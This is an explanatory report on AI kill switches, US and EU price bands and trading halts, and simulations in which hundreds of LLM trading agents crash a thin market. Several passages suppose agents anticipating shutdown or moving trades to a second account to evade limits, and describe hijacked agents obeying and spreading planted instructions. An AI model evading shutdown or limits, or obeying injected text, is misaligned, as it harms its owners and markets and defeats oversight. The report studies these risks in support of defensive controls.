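The widest proposal would let the UK government shut down AI workloads, the computing jobs that train or run models. This could stop a trading agent, but it might also stop models running for hospitals and shops in the same data centre. No such power appears to be in force, and ministers seem unlikely to seek one soon. Hale (2026) reported on September 14 in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch.

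American lawmakers want AI kill switches too. Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Knight had trouble with the same questions inside a single company, even though it was losing its own money with every minute of delay. A government would be risking other people's money, probably with worse information, and it would face blame for shutting a system down needlessly or too late.

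### Stopping a system that the firm depends on

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, doubts that kill switches will work on AI. In *AI and financial stability*, a presentation to a conference on banking supervision, Danielsson (2025) argues that AI systems "cannot simply be turned off". Other systems may need the AI to function, and a shutdown might cause more disruption than it prevents. Several firms' AIs may also be interacting, so that stopping one leaves the rest running, and an AI may anticipate a shutdown and adapt to it.

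Dependence is a serious worry because a firm might use the same model to forecast prices, value its positions and manage its hedges. If it turns the model off during a crisis, it loses all three when it most needs them. Danielsson also expects automation to eliminate many junior jobs in risk and operations, which would leave fewer people able to take over. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members of an advisory group on AI had a similar concern and asked whether using a kill switch on a faulty system might also block payments across the financial system.

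But a firm can cut an agent's authority to trade without turning off the model. The gateway rejects the agent's orders, while the model continues to value positions and forecast prices. It can also keep suggesting trades, as long as a person has to approve them. The same approach works in the payments example if the firm has given trading and payments separate permissions, but if one login covers both, cutting it stops both.

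A firm could also let the agent make only those trades that reduce risk. The simplest version of this rule looks at one instrument at a time. Let q be the agent's position, positive if it owns the instrument and negative if it has sold it short, and let x be the size of a new order, positive for a purchase. The gateway accepts the order only if x and q have opposite signs and

|x| ≤ |q|.

It must also count orders that are still waiting, or the agent could send ten orders that each sell the whole position.

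This simple version fails for hedges. The agent in the earlier example owns $5 million of shares and has sold $3 million of futures. Buying back the futures would pass the test because it shrinks the futures position to zero, but it would leave all $5 million of shares unprotected. Selling another $2 million of futures would complete the hedge, but it would fail the test. The gateway has to apply the test to the combined exposure instead, which is 5 − 3 = $2 million. It would then reject buying back the futures, which raises the exposure to $5 million, and accept selling $2 million more, which lowers it to zero. Calculating the combined exposure requires an estimate of how closely the shares and the futures move together, and the firm shouldn't get that estimate from the model it has just stopped trusting.

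Danielsson's point about disruption is harder to answer. It is a weak objection to a switch for one agent but a strong one to the kind of market-wide switch that Breeden asked about. SMARS generally accounted for about 1% of trading in US-listed shares, or slightly more. Disconnecting it would have inconvenienced Knight's customers, but the market could surely have coped, and the disruption would have done far less damage than the 45 minutes of unwanted orders. If many firms relied on the same model to quote prices and all had to stop in the same minute, their offers to buy and sell would vanish together. A firm without authority to trade can't offer anyone a price, even if its model is still running.

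That an AI might anticipate a shutdown is more speculative, and Danielsson gives no example of a trading system that has done so. If an agent learned to stay just under a $2 million limit, the limit would be working as intended. An agent that moved its trading to a second account would be more worrying. A kill switch in the gateway works even if the agent anticipates it, but only if all of the agent's orders go through that gateway.

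McKee (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, a paper mainly about AI laboratories, argues that control requires a stop that someone has used or tested, and a named person who has the authority to stop the system and something to lose by failing to act. A firm can find out whether it depends too heavily on an agent by cutting off the agent's trading on an ordinary morning and seeing whether the staff can manage the positions without it. If they can't, Danielsson is right about that firm, and it should fix the problem before it gives the agent more money to trade.

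## Price bands and trading halts

Price bands and trading halts restrict everyone's trading in a stock, or in the whole market, when prices move too fast or too far. They are the main automatic defence against herding because, unlike a kill switch, they work without anyone having to know whose orders to stop.

### How the US price bands work

The Limit Up-Limit Down rule gives each US stock an upper and a lower price and forbids trades outside them between 9:30 a.m. and 4 p.m. The exchanges' current rulebook appears in the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026). It starts from a reference price R, the plain average of the stock's trade prices over the previous five minutes. The bands are then

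lower band = R × (1 − w) and upper band = R × (1 + w),

where the width w depends on the kind of stock and its closing price the day before.

| Previous close | Large companies and heavily traded funds | Other stocks and funds |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3 | 5% | 10% |
| $0.75 to $3 | 20% | 20% |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

The plan doubles these widths during the last 25 minutes of the day for the large companies and for any stock at $3 or less. It also widens them for leveraged funds, which aim to multiply an index's daily moves.

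A new average replaces the reference price, R, only if it differs from R by at least 1%, and each reference price stays in force for at least 30 seconds.

When a stock's price reaches a band, trading can continue for up to 15 seconds before a pause. Suppose the lower band is $95 and the lowest offer to sell drops to $95. The stock enters a "limit state", during which people can still trade at $95 or above. If buyers take all the offers at $95 within 15 seconds, or the sellers withdraw them, trading continues with new bands. Otherwise, the exchange where the company is listed declares a five-minute pause.

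During the pause, traders can post and cancel orders but can't trade. The listing exchange then tries to reopen the stock with an auction, which gathers the waiting orders and fills as many as it can at a single price. If reopening takes longer than five minutes, the pause continues, and the other exchanges have to wait for new price bands before they resume trading. A stock that is still paused ten minutes before the close goes straight to the closing auction.

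Pauses are much more common among smaller companies than among the largest ones. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states and 10,763 pauses, or about 43 pauses a day. The thousand or so largest companies together averaged fewer than one pause a day, while some 4,400 smaller companies with share prices of $3 or more together averaged about 31. Only 11% of limit states became pauses, so the offers at the band usually disappeared within 15 seconds. A stock can leave a limit state and keep falling within lower bands, however, so this doesn't prove that prices recovered.

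The committee saw no need to change the bands. Its members, the exchanges and FINRA, wrote the rule. The committee judges the rule mainly by counting pauses, but a count can't show how prices would have moved without the pauses.

### A 7.5% fall without a pause

Take a large company whose stock has been trading steadily at $100. The price then falls by $1.50 a minute for five minutes, with trades spread evenly over the time. The average for those five minutes is halfway between $100 and $92.50, or $96.25, and the lower band is

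$96.25 × 0.95 = $91.44.

A stock with a 5% price band can fall 7.5% in five minutes, from $100 to $92.50, without triggering a trading pause. The band moves down with the price, so the price can stay above the lower limit.

This calculation leaves out several parts of the real rule, most importantly the 1% step, which makes the reference price lag in a falling market. After five minutes R would still be about $97.03, which puts the band at $92.18, 32 cents below the price. If the stock kept falling at the same pace, it would reach the band two or three minutes later, after falling about 11% in total.

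Every trade counts equally in the average, whatever its size. If trading speeds up as the price drops, the low prices dominate the average and the band moves down faster, which gives the stock more room to fall. The limit state also depends on the best offer, which is usually slightly above the last trade. A smaller company would have a 10% band, which this fall would not come close to reaching.

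So the rule restricts the speed of a fall far more than its size. With the 1% step included, a steady fall slower than about 1.7% a minute never reaches the limit of a 5% band. A stock that lost 1% a minute for half an hour would be down 26% without a pause. Even a drop as fast as the one in European shares during Citigroup's accident in 2022, about 4% in five minutes, would be too slow to pause trading in a typical large US stock.

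Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) gives traders time to respond when prices collapse within a minute or two, as they might if many agents reacted to the same false headline. It doesn't provide containment if that means keeping a stock's drawdown below a set level. Agents that sold gradually all afternoon could do more damage without ever triggering it.

### Halting the whole market

A separate rule measures how far the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen from a fixed point, its close the day before.

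| Fall in the index | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 7% | All US stock and stock-option trading stops for 15 minutes |
| 13% | Trading stops for another 15 minutes |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day |

If the index had closed at 6,000, the three triggers would be 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. The 7% and 13% halts can each happen only once a day and only before 3:25 p.m., while the 20% halt can be triggered at any time until the close. A slow decline can trigger a halt without any stock reaching its price band. But one company's shares could become worthless without the index falling by nearly 7%.

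European exchanges have more freedom. EU law requires them to be able to halt or restrict trading when a price moves sharply, but each exchange sets its own thresholds. Typically, an exchange sets one range around the last price and another around an earlier reference, such as the price in the latest auction. If the next trade would fall outside either range, a "volatility interruption" switches the stock from continuous trading to an auction lasting a few minutes. There is no 15-second wait, and no EU-wide halt tied to an index. Trading in a share may therefore stop in one place and continue in another.

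### The Flash Crash of 2010

The present US rules are a response to the crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. Between 2:32 and 2:45 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell about 9%, then recovered within minutes. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), a study by the exchanges and FINRA, explains that trading continued because the lowest threshold for a market-wide halt was then a 10% fall. That halt also couldn't happen after 2:30, so a slightly deeper crash wouldn't have triggered it either. About 86% of securities stayed within 10% of their 2:40 price, but a few traded for a penny.

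Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) traced the fall to the market in E-mini futures, which are contracts on the S&P 500. According to their final report, as summarised in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a fund manager's algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. In all, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts and investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000, leaving short-term traders to absorb about 30,000.

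At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME, the Chicago futures exchange, paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Selling pressure then eased and buyers returned. The futures began to recover, and then so did the largest fund that tracks the same index.

The five-second pause may have turned the market. The timing fits, and the recovery didn't depend on the original seller giving up, because the fund manager's algorithm kept selling until 2:51 while prices rose. The shortage of buyers seems to have been the bigger problem, and a pause gives buyers a chance to return. Most of those who did were probably programs, since few people can rethink a position in five seconds. But prices had already dropped far enough to attract bargain hunters, who might have appeared without a pause. The pause also covered only futures. A second shortage of buyers was developing in individual shares at about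 the same time, and nothing comparable stopped trading in those.

Regulators responded with temporary halts for single stocks, which LULD replaced from 2013, and with the 7%, 13% and 20% triggers.

### August 24, 2015

LULD's worst morning came two years later, when US stocks opened sharply lower after steep falls in Chinese shares. Many companies' shares started trading late, and SEC staff later counted nearly 1,300 pauses that day in 471 stocks and funds.

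Exchange-traded funds were affected most. Each fund holds a basket of shares, and trading firms normally keep the fund's price close to the basket's value. If the fund becomes cheaper than its basket, they buy the fund and sell the shares inside it. That morning they often couldn't, because many of those shares hadn't opened or had paused. The firms could neither value the baskets reliably nor hedge what they bought, so they bid much lower or withdrew. Some broad index funds briefly traded more than 20% below the value of their holdings. Pauses then interrupted the rebound too, because the price bands limit rapid rises as well as falls.

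Part of the trouble came from how the plan chose its first reference price. If a stock's opening auction produced no trade, the plan used the midpoint between the best bid and the best offer, which can be far apart in a panic. With a bid of $20 and an offer of $50, the midpoint is $35, even if the stock is worth $48. A 10% band around $35 has an upper limit of $38.50, so anyone trying to trade near $48 pushes the stock into a limit state.

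An amendment in 2016 replaced the midpoint with the previous day's close. The frequency of pauses then fell by more than 75%, according to Hughes's SEC staff paper, *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*. The reduction was largest among smaller companies and in the first half-hour of trading. Calmer markets might explain some of the drop, but its size suggests that most of the earlier pauses resulted more from the old formula than from disorderly trading.

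### March 2020

The market-wide halts in their current form were first used during the COVID-19 panic, when the 7% trigger stopped trading four times in ten days.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

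The MWCB Working Group found that more than 9,000 stocks and funds stopped trading promptly in each market-wide halt, and that every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The links to other markets were weaker. CME didn't receive the stock exchanges' data feed, so its staff waited to hear about each halt on a conference call and then stopped futures trading by hand, about a minute late. Around 4,400 contracts traded during those delays. The options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that had arrived after the halts began.

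Whether the halts calmed the market is less certain. The group concluded that they appeared to, "without causing harm", because prices fluctuated less from second to second after trading resumed. In its summary, the group reported that volatility returned to January's level, but its detailed results show that only funds came close to that level, while shares settled to what was normal for that turbulent spring. Volatility also tends to subside after a shock with or without a halt. The group consisted of the exchanges and FINRA, advised by large trading firms, so it was reviewing its members' own rule.

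On March 16, the halt came one second into the session, before most S&P 500 stocks had held their opening auctions, so there was hardly any trading to interrupt. More single-stock pauses followed than on any of the other three halt days, and most were in rising stocks.

Single-stock pauses were widespread throughout March. Law360's *March Trading Halts May Complicate Securities Class Actions* reports that over 28% of the stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq had at least one that month, compared with 1.4% in January.

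The exchanges have since tightened some of the procedures. After a halt, S&P 500 futures now reopen five minutes before stocks, which gives stock traders a price to start from. In 2022, according to an SEC release, the New York Stock Exchange proposed requiring participation in industry-wide tests and a report to the SEC after every halt.

### The magnet effect

Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts, and their selling can trigger it. Economists call this the magnet effect. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model in which the effect arises from investors' sensible decisions. They compared the same market with and without a market-wide halt, so any difference in prices had to come from the halt.

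In the model, a halt makes shares riskier to own because investors who planned to sell if the news got worse can't do so until trading resumes. As the price nears the level that triggers a halt, more investors try to reduce their holdings. The price has to fall until others are willing to hold the shares through the halt, and this fall brings the trigger even closer.

A much simpler sum shows why the last stretch is the worst. Let V be what the market would be worth if no halt were possible, p the probability of a halt, and c the discount investors demand for being locked in. The price is then

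P = V − c × p.

Suppose bad news lowers V by one percentage point. P falls by one point at first, which makes a halt more likely, which lowers P again. If p rises by s for each point that P falls, the total fall is

1 ÷ (1 − c × s) points.

With a discount of one point and s = 0.2, news that would otherwise lower the price by one point lowers it by 1.25 points. Closer to the trigger, each further drop raises the chance of a halt by more, so s increases. If s reaches 0.5, the same news lowers the price by two points. These numbers are invented, but Chen and colleagues' full model shows the same pattern: volatility rises at an increasing rate as the price nears the trigger.

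*The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, by Vereckey, describes a study of E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market approached a trigger, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume rose, and further sharp drops became more likely. This is reasonable but not decisive evidence that the trigger itself adds to volatility. A market that has just lost 6% is usually volatile whether or not trading would halt at 7%, and it is hard to separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of the news.

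Studies of the March 2020 trading halts disagree about how traders behave just before a halt. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, examined nine halts in six countries and found that price moves accelerated substantially beforehand and that traders behaved increasingly alike. Markets became steadier after most of the halts. Researchers at the World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) studied the four American halts and found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before them rather than rush to sell.

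Both findings could be true. If buyers withdraw because they fear being locked in, the order book thins and a modest amount of selling moves the price further. Prices would then accelerate towards the trigger without a rush to sell, and the result for investors would be much the same.

The MWCB Working Group also rejected the magnet effect, but its reasoning is weak. It pointed out that on March 11 the index fell 6.07% and went no lower, and that after each halt prices continued past 7% without reaching 13%. Neither observation contradicts the theory, which predicts that prices fall faster as they approach a trigger, not that they always reach it or stay there afterwards. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening, after heavy overnight selling in futures, so there was almost no approach to observe. Only the March 18 halt followed a gradual decline.

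The effect looks most plausible where the triggers are tight. In October 1997 the US market stopped for 30 minutes after falling about 4.5%. It hit the second trigger, at about 7%, 24 minutes after reopening and closed for the day. Regulators and exchanges later suspected that setting the two triggers so close together had added to the selling. In January 2016 China introduced a market-wide halt with a 5% threshold. It was triggered on two of its first four days, and China abolished it. Hui Chen, who helped develop the model, told Vereckey that volatile markets need wider thresholds and that regulators should look for direct signs of disorder and not rely on prices alone. Chen saw no obvious signs of disorder before the American halts of March 2020 and thought the market would probably have been fine without them.

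All these traders were people or conventional algorithms. An LLM agent can look up the trigger and work out how far the market is from it, and thousands of agents sharing one model might decide to exit their positions at the same time. So far, researchers can study this only in simulations.

### Hours and markets without protection

Price bands apply for six and a half hours of what is now a 23-hour trading day. Several US exchanges began trading overnight on December 6, 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US stock markets launch overnight trading* (2026). Private venues already offered overnight trading, but overnight trades through brokers and investment banks made up only 0.8% of the total in the spring.

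| Eastern time | LULD price band | Automatic pause |
|---|---|---|
| 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. | Moves with the price | Yes |
| 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. | None | No |
| 8 p.m. to 9 p.m. | Exchanges closed | – |
| 9 p.m. to 4 a.m. | Fixed, at least 20% each way | No |
| 4 a.m. to 9:30 a.m. | None | No |

The overnight band comes from the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), issued in August. It uses two reference prices, the official close and the last sale of a standard-sized lot as of 7:45 p.m. The band runs from 20% below the lower price to 20% above the higher one. If a stock closed at $50 and that last sale was at $45, it can trade overnight at $36 to $60. An agent could therefore sell at 28% below the close without breaching the band.

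Low-priced stocks have even less protection, because the band must extend at least $3 each way for any stock that closed at $1 or more. That is wider than 20% for prices under $15. A $5 stock can trade between $2 and $8, and a $2.50 stock has no effective floor. For stocks that closed below $1, the minimum is $1 each way, so a 50-cent stock can triple. Low-priced stocks are also often thinly traded, and a few hundred small agent accounts could move the price of a thinly traded stock.

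The exchanges left out automatic pauses because they doubted that enough orders would be waiting at night to reopen a stock fairly. The listing exchange may halt a stock at its discretion, and the halt lasts for the rest of the overnight session. The exchanges expect the band to affect about one stock or fund a day, based on data from Blue Ocean, a private venue that already rejects orders 20% away from its reference price. They had no record of the rejected orders, so they used moves of 18% as a stand-in for orders likely to reach the 20% limit. Their estimate may not hold once more people and more agents trade at night.

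The exchanges end the overnight band at 4 a.m. because companies often publish their results before the market opens, and a band based on the previous day's prices would hinder legitimate price changes in response. This reasoning is sound for news, but it means the band offers no protection against a malfunction at 5 a.m.

Market-wide halts don't work at night either, because the system that triggers them doesn't start monitoring the index until 9:30 a.m. S&P 500 futures have had their own overnight limit of 7% since October 2020. The futures can therefore be stuck at 7% down while the underlying shares keep falling towards 20%.

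The safeguards also have gaps during the trading day. After 3:25 p.m., only a 20% fall halts the whole market. Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) price bands don't cover options, which Robinhood customers' AI agents can now trade, although options trading does stop when the whole market halts.

Even in a covered stock, trading can stall without triggering an automatic pause. If the best bid is below the lower band while the best offer is inside it, nobody can sell to the highest bidder, but the stock isn't in a limit state, so the countdown to a pause doesn't start. The plan calls this a straddle state and lets the listing exchange decide whether to pause trading. The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted more than a million straddle states in 2025 and found that some securities can spend a significant part of the day in one.

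The exchanges plan to replace the fixed overnight bands with moving ones and hope to have them running by the last quarter of 2027. Until then, when a Robinhood customer's agent trades a large company's shares overnight, the price band is at least four times as wide as the usual daytime one.

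## Simulated markets with many AI agents

Nobody has measured how much AI agents herd in a real market. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on LLM trading agents, found no study that applied the standard measures of herding to live agent trading. The evidence comes from simulations, in which researchers choose what the agents can see, how often they trade and how easily the price moves, and different choices have led to nearly opposite conclusions.

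The simulation most directly relevant to market safeguards is in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* by Wang and Saxena (2026), two computer scientists at Texas A&M University. They first reviewed 15 academic designs for LLM trading agents. None of the papers described a way to stop trading without waiting for the model to respond. Seven designs had released code, and none of the seven enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. These are research prototypes that can't send orders to a broker by themselves, so anyone who connects one to a real account has to add the limits. Wang and Saxena then simulated what might happen if many people connected agents without adding them.

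### How three models reacted to bad news

They first measured how LLMs trade. They gave 108 market descriptions to three models, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash, and asked each model for an order three times per description. Every description listed a stock's recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, either just bought or held at a 3% loss. Half also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts.

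DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they saw the report, and Luna sold 77% of the time. Each sale covered all or nearly all of the 300 shares. In a further test of DeepSeek and Luna, both sold in most cases when the news was instead a chief executive's resignation or a cut to the company's forecasts.

Without a headline, the models' behavior had little in common. Luna never traded. DeepSeek tended to sell after a steep fall if it was already losing money, and did so in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes. Gemini often bought after a fall, though it sometimes sold if it was losing money.

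Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. One of them, a fake press release, had wiped $2.2 billion off the market value of the technology company Emulex in 16 minutes.

| Hoax | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold | Luna sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account, 2013 | 99% | 96% | Almost never |
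| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | 99% | 90% | Almost never |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 25% | 97% | 0% |

Luna nearly always held its shares after the Associated Press and Pentagon reports, and its stated reason was usually that the news needed confirmation. That is encouraging, but it sold every time after the Emulex release, perhaps because a press release looks like ordinary company news.

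Gemini's result for the Associated Press tweet depended on whether the tweet named Barack Obama. With the original wording, which included his name, Gemini sold only 28% of the time, and most of its other replies identified the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. When Wang and Saxena replaced the name with "the President", sales rose to the 96% in the table. Gemini apparently recognized the old hoax from its training data, which would not help it detect a new one.

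### How the simulated market works

The market has one stock, worth exactly $100, and runs for an hour in steps of one second. In each step,

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + a little random noise.

The number λ (lambda) is the price impact of one share. It starts at $0.0004, so a net sale of 1,000 shares lowers the price by 40 cents. If the past minute has been turbulent, λ rises to as much as five times that level, which imitates how liquidity falls in a panic.

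"Value traders" know what the stock is worth and pull the price back towards $100. For every dollar the price is below that, they buy 80 shares a second. If someone sells S shares a second for long enough, the price settles where the value traders buy them all, which is

S ÷ 80 dollars below $100.

This explains two of the three shocks that Wang and Saxena tested. In one, a program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. The formula gives a fall of $2.50, and the simulated price fell 2.6%. In the other, the "outside crash", a program sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, or 733 a second. The formula gives a fall of $9.17, and the simulated price fell 9.2%, about as much as in the Flash Crash of 2010. The third shock, the fake SEC headline, lowers the price by only 0.1% if no agents are present.

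Wang and Saxena then added up to 800 agents with 300 shares each. Each agent decides once every 240 seconds, roughly the time TradingAgents, a popular free program, took to reach a decision in its fastest setting. The agents don't all decide in the same second. To avoid calling an LLM for every decision, the simulation has each agent buy or sell with the probability its model showed in the earlier test, given the recent price change and the agent's own profit or loss. As a check, Luna made the decisions live after the headline in 15 runs, and the market crashed just as often.

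### What 400 agents did to the price

With 400 agents, the fake headline caused a flash crash (a fall of at least 5%) in every run with every model. The price fell about 9.6% on average before recovering. Smaller groups crashed the market less often: 100 DeepSeek agents did so in 2% of runs, and 200 did so in 92%.

The 400 agents owned 120,000 shares, the same number that the ten-minute program sold while the price fell only 2.6%. Part of the difference is that the agents sold faster. The headline reached 14 in every 15 agents, so about 112,000 shares came up for sale within four minutes, or 467 a second. If those shares had arrived steadily, the price would have fallen about $5.80. The rest of the fall probably comes from clustering, since each agent sells 300 shares at once and several orders may arrive within seconds while liquidity is thin. A further test supports this explanation. When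 agents split each sale into four smaller orders, 200 agents no longer crashed the market, although 400 still did in every run.

The agents' owners paid for most of this. With 400 agents, the owners ended up 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares. Someone who sold the stock short (sold borrowed shares to buy back later at a lower price) before posting the headline would have made money without hacking any of the agents.

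DeepSeek's agents reacted to falling prices alone, without false news or an attacker. Four hundred of them deepened the outside crash from 9.2% to 17.3% and the slower program's fall from 2.6% to 6.7%. Gemini's agents made the outside crash only slightly worse, at 10.8%, and Luna's had no effect because Luna doesn't trade on price changes. The fake headline was dangerous with all three models, but the damage from an ordinary fall depended heavily on which model people used.

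When the DeepSeek agents made decisions faster, every 60 seconds, the outside crash deepened to 35.9% because they could sell sooner as prices fell. The problem may therefore not go away as models get quicker.

### Why the price band didn't stop it

Wang and Saxena added a version of the LULD rule with a 5% band. The headline triggered no pauses in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

As with the stock that could fall 7.5% in five minutes without a pause, the band follows the five-minute average down, so it doesn't block agents that take four minutes to sell. If they had all sold within a second, the average would barely have moved, and the rule would have blocked trades below about $95.

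The band helped a little with 400 DeepSeek agents, reducing the average fall from 9.6% to 8.2%, presumably because the price sometimes touched the band but didn't stay there for the 15 seconds needed to start a pause. In the outside crash, trading paused twice per run, and the fall with DeepSeek agents shrank from 17.3% to 12.9%.

The result of zero in 300 probably depends on the simulated rule leaving out the 1% step that makes the real band lag behind a falling price. With that step, a steady fall of $2 a minute from $100 would reach the band just before the end of the third minute, and a pause might follow. But most stocks as thinly traded as the simulated one have a 10% band, which a fall of 9.6% over several minutes wouldn't reach under either version of the rule.

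### The controls that worked

Wang and Saxena tested three controls that could run in the software around an agent. An order freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within 60 seconds, without calling the LLM. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position, and caps its holding at 300 shares. A source check lets the agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

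The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | Fake headline | Ten-minute selling program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Order freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

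The order freeze was the most useful single control. It worked against all three shocks because it responds to a falling price, whatever the cause. The loss limit was weaker against the headline shock because agents can sell on bad news before they lose anything, and 6% of those runs still crashed.

The source check did not address falling prices, and a second outlet may copy the first. When the check failed for half of 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in 88% of runs. Checking only who published the news would be even weaker. The four real hoaxes came through a hacked news account, fake verified accounts and a press-release service, so most of them would probably have passed that check.

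The order freeze also stopped trading when nothing was wrong. In an hour without a shock, it halted DeepSeek's agents 0.6 times on average and Gemini's 2.4 times, because Gemini's own trades were enough to move the price. A less sensitive trigger cut these false halts to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour while still preventing nearly all of the damage. Real markets would probably produce more false halts, because the simulated noise is very mild and real prices often jump for ordinary reasons. Based on the size of the simulated noise, the standard trigger works out to a fall of roughly 20 cents on a $100 share.

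A freeze could trap investors in a stock whose price should fall. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the stock's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price about 10% below the new value, and their owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points behind investors who had held on. With the order freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. This is reassuring for a sudden, one-off loss of value, but not for a decline that lasts for days.

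### Why selling at a loss made things worse

Many investors protect themselves with a stop-loss order, which sells automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

When the price has fallen 3%, the first stop-losses sell. Their sales lower the price further, which sets off more stop-losses, and so on until nobody has shares left to sell. Selling all 120,000 shares at once would lower the price by

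120,000 × $0.0004 = $48,

even at the lowest level of price impact, and λ can rise to five times that in a panic. The value traders can't keep up. With the price $10 too low, they buy only 800 shares a second.

The 50 runs that didn't collapse may have been the ones where Luna's agents faced the ten-minute selling program, because a 2.6% fall never reaches a 3% trigger. The order freeze didn't prevent the collapses after the outside crash, since stop-loss orders bypassed it. The damage would be smaller if investors had bought at widely different prices and their triggers were further apart. A real price band would probably also catch a collapse this fast.

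Whether a safeguard halts trading or sells seems to matter more than its exact threshold. A stop-loss may be sensible for one investor whose sale barely moves the price. If hundreds of agents holding the same stock have one, each sale lowers the price and causes a loss for the next owner.

Loss limits are also harder to set for options. Wang and Saxena give the example of an agent that sells one option and buys another to limit its possible loss to $400. If the agent skips the purchase, perhaps because a planted article persuades it that the protection is unnecessary, it can lose $9,900. A cap on order size wouldn't catch this, so the limit has to apply to the largest possible loss on the whole position.

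Controls based on prices and positions also work on agents that an outsider has hijacked. Suppose a hijacked agent posts a message that k other agents read, and each follows and reposts it with probability p. One hijacked agent creates k × p more, and the message can keep spreading if that number is above 1. Wang and Saxena took p from a test in which the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, obeyed planted instructions 10.7% of the time. At that rate, a message could keep spreading with ten readers per post, because 10 × 0.107 = 1.07. The number needed is probably higher, since an agent that obeys a message won't always repost it. Even so, training the models to resist such messages wouldn't be enough on a forum that thousands of agents read.

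### How much of this carries over to a real market

The timing of the agents' decisions strongly affects whether the market crashes. In the main experiment, every agent decides once every 240 seconds, so nearly all the sales arrive within four minutes. When Wang and Saxena gave each agent its own cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market after the headline in 13% of runs, compared with every run in the main experiment. Six hundred agents still crashed it in 97% of runs, so varying the timing only raised the number of agents needed for a crash.

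Real agents don't share a clock, so the 13% figure is more realistic in one respect. But if their owners set them to respond to news alerts, many could start at the same moment, and their sales would then arrive closer together than in the main experiment.

Other changes had mixed effects. A market with twice as many value traders withstood 200 agents but not 400. Mixing the three models barely helped, since all of them tend to sell in response to the headline. Giving the agents five different personalities, including a buy-and-hold saver and a day trader, cut crashes with 200 DeepSeek agents from about 90% of runs to 4%, but the market still crashed in every run with 400.

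The amount of money involved is a bigger reason for caution. Each simulated agent owns $30,000 of the same stock, whereas Robinhood's agentic accounts held about $1,700 on average this autumn. In a market five times deeper, 1,500 agents caused a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is only about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts, but the simulated agents' combined holdings are $45 million, close to 18% of everything in those accounts in October. More than 26,000 average customers would have to put all their money in the same stock to reach that sum. Crashing a very small company's shares would take much less money, so this kind of crash seems most likely to happen there first.

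The simulated market also has only one stock, so a crash can't spread to others, and it has no professional market makers who might step in or withdraw. Its traders are very simple. The value traders always know the right price and never panic, which probably makes the market steadier than a real one. The agents remember only their own position and can't look for a second source unless the source check forces them to.

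On balance, the experiment is good evidence of how ordinary orders can crash a thin market without triggering a price band, and of why a halt is safer than a forced sale. The figure of 400 agents is not a forecast for any real stock.

### Why other experiments found less herding

An experiment at the Federal Reserve seems to contradict these results. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a study of 32 finance professionals using four LLMs instead, and found that the models herded less than the professionals had.

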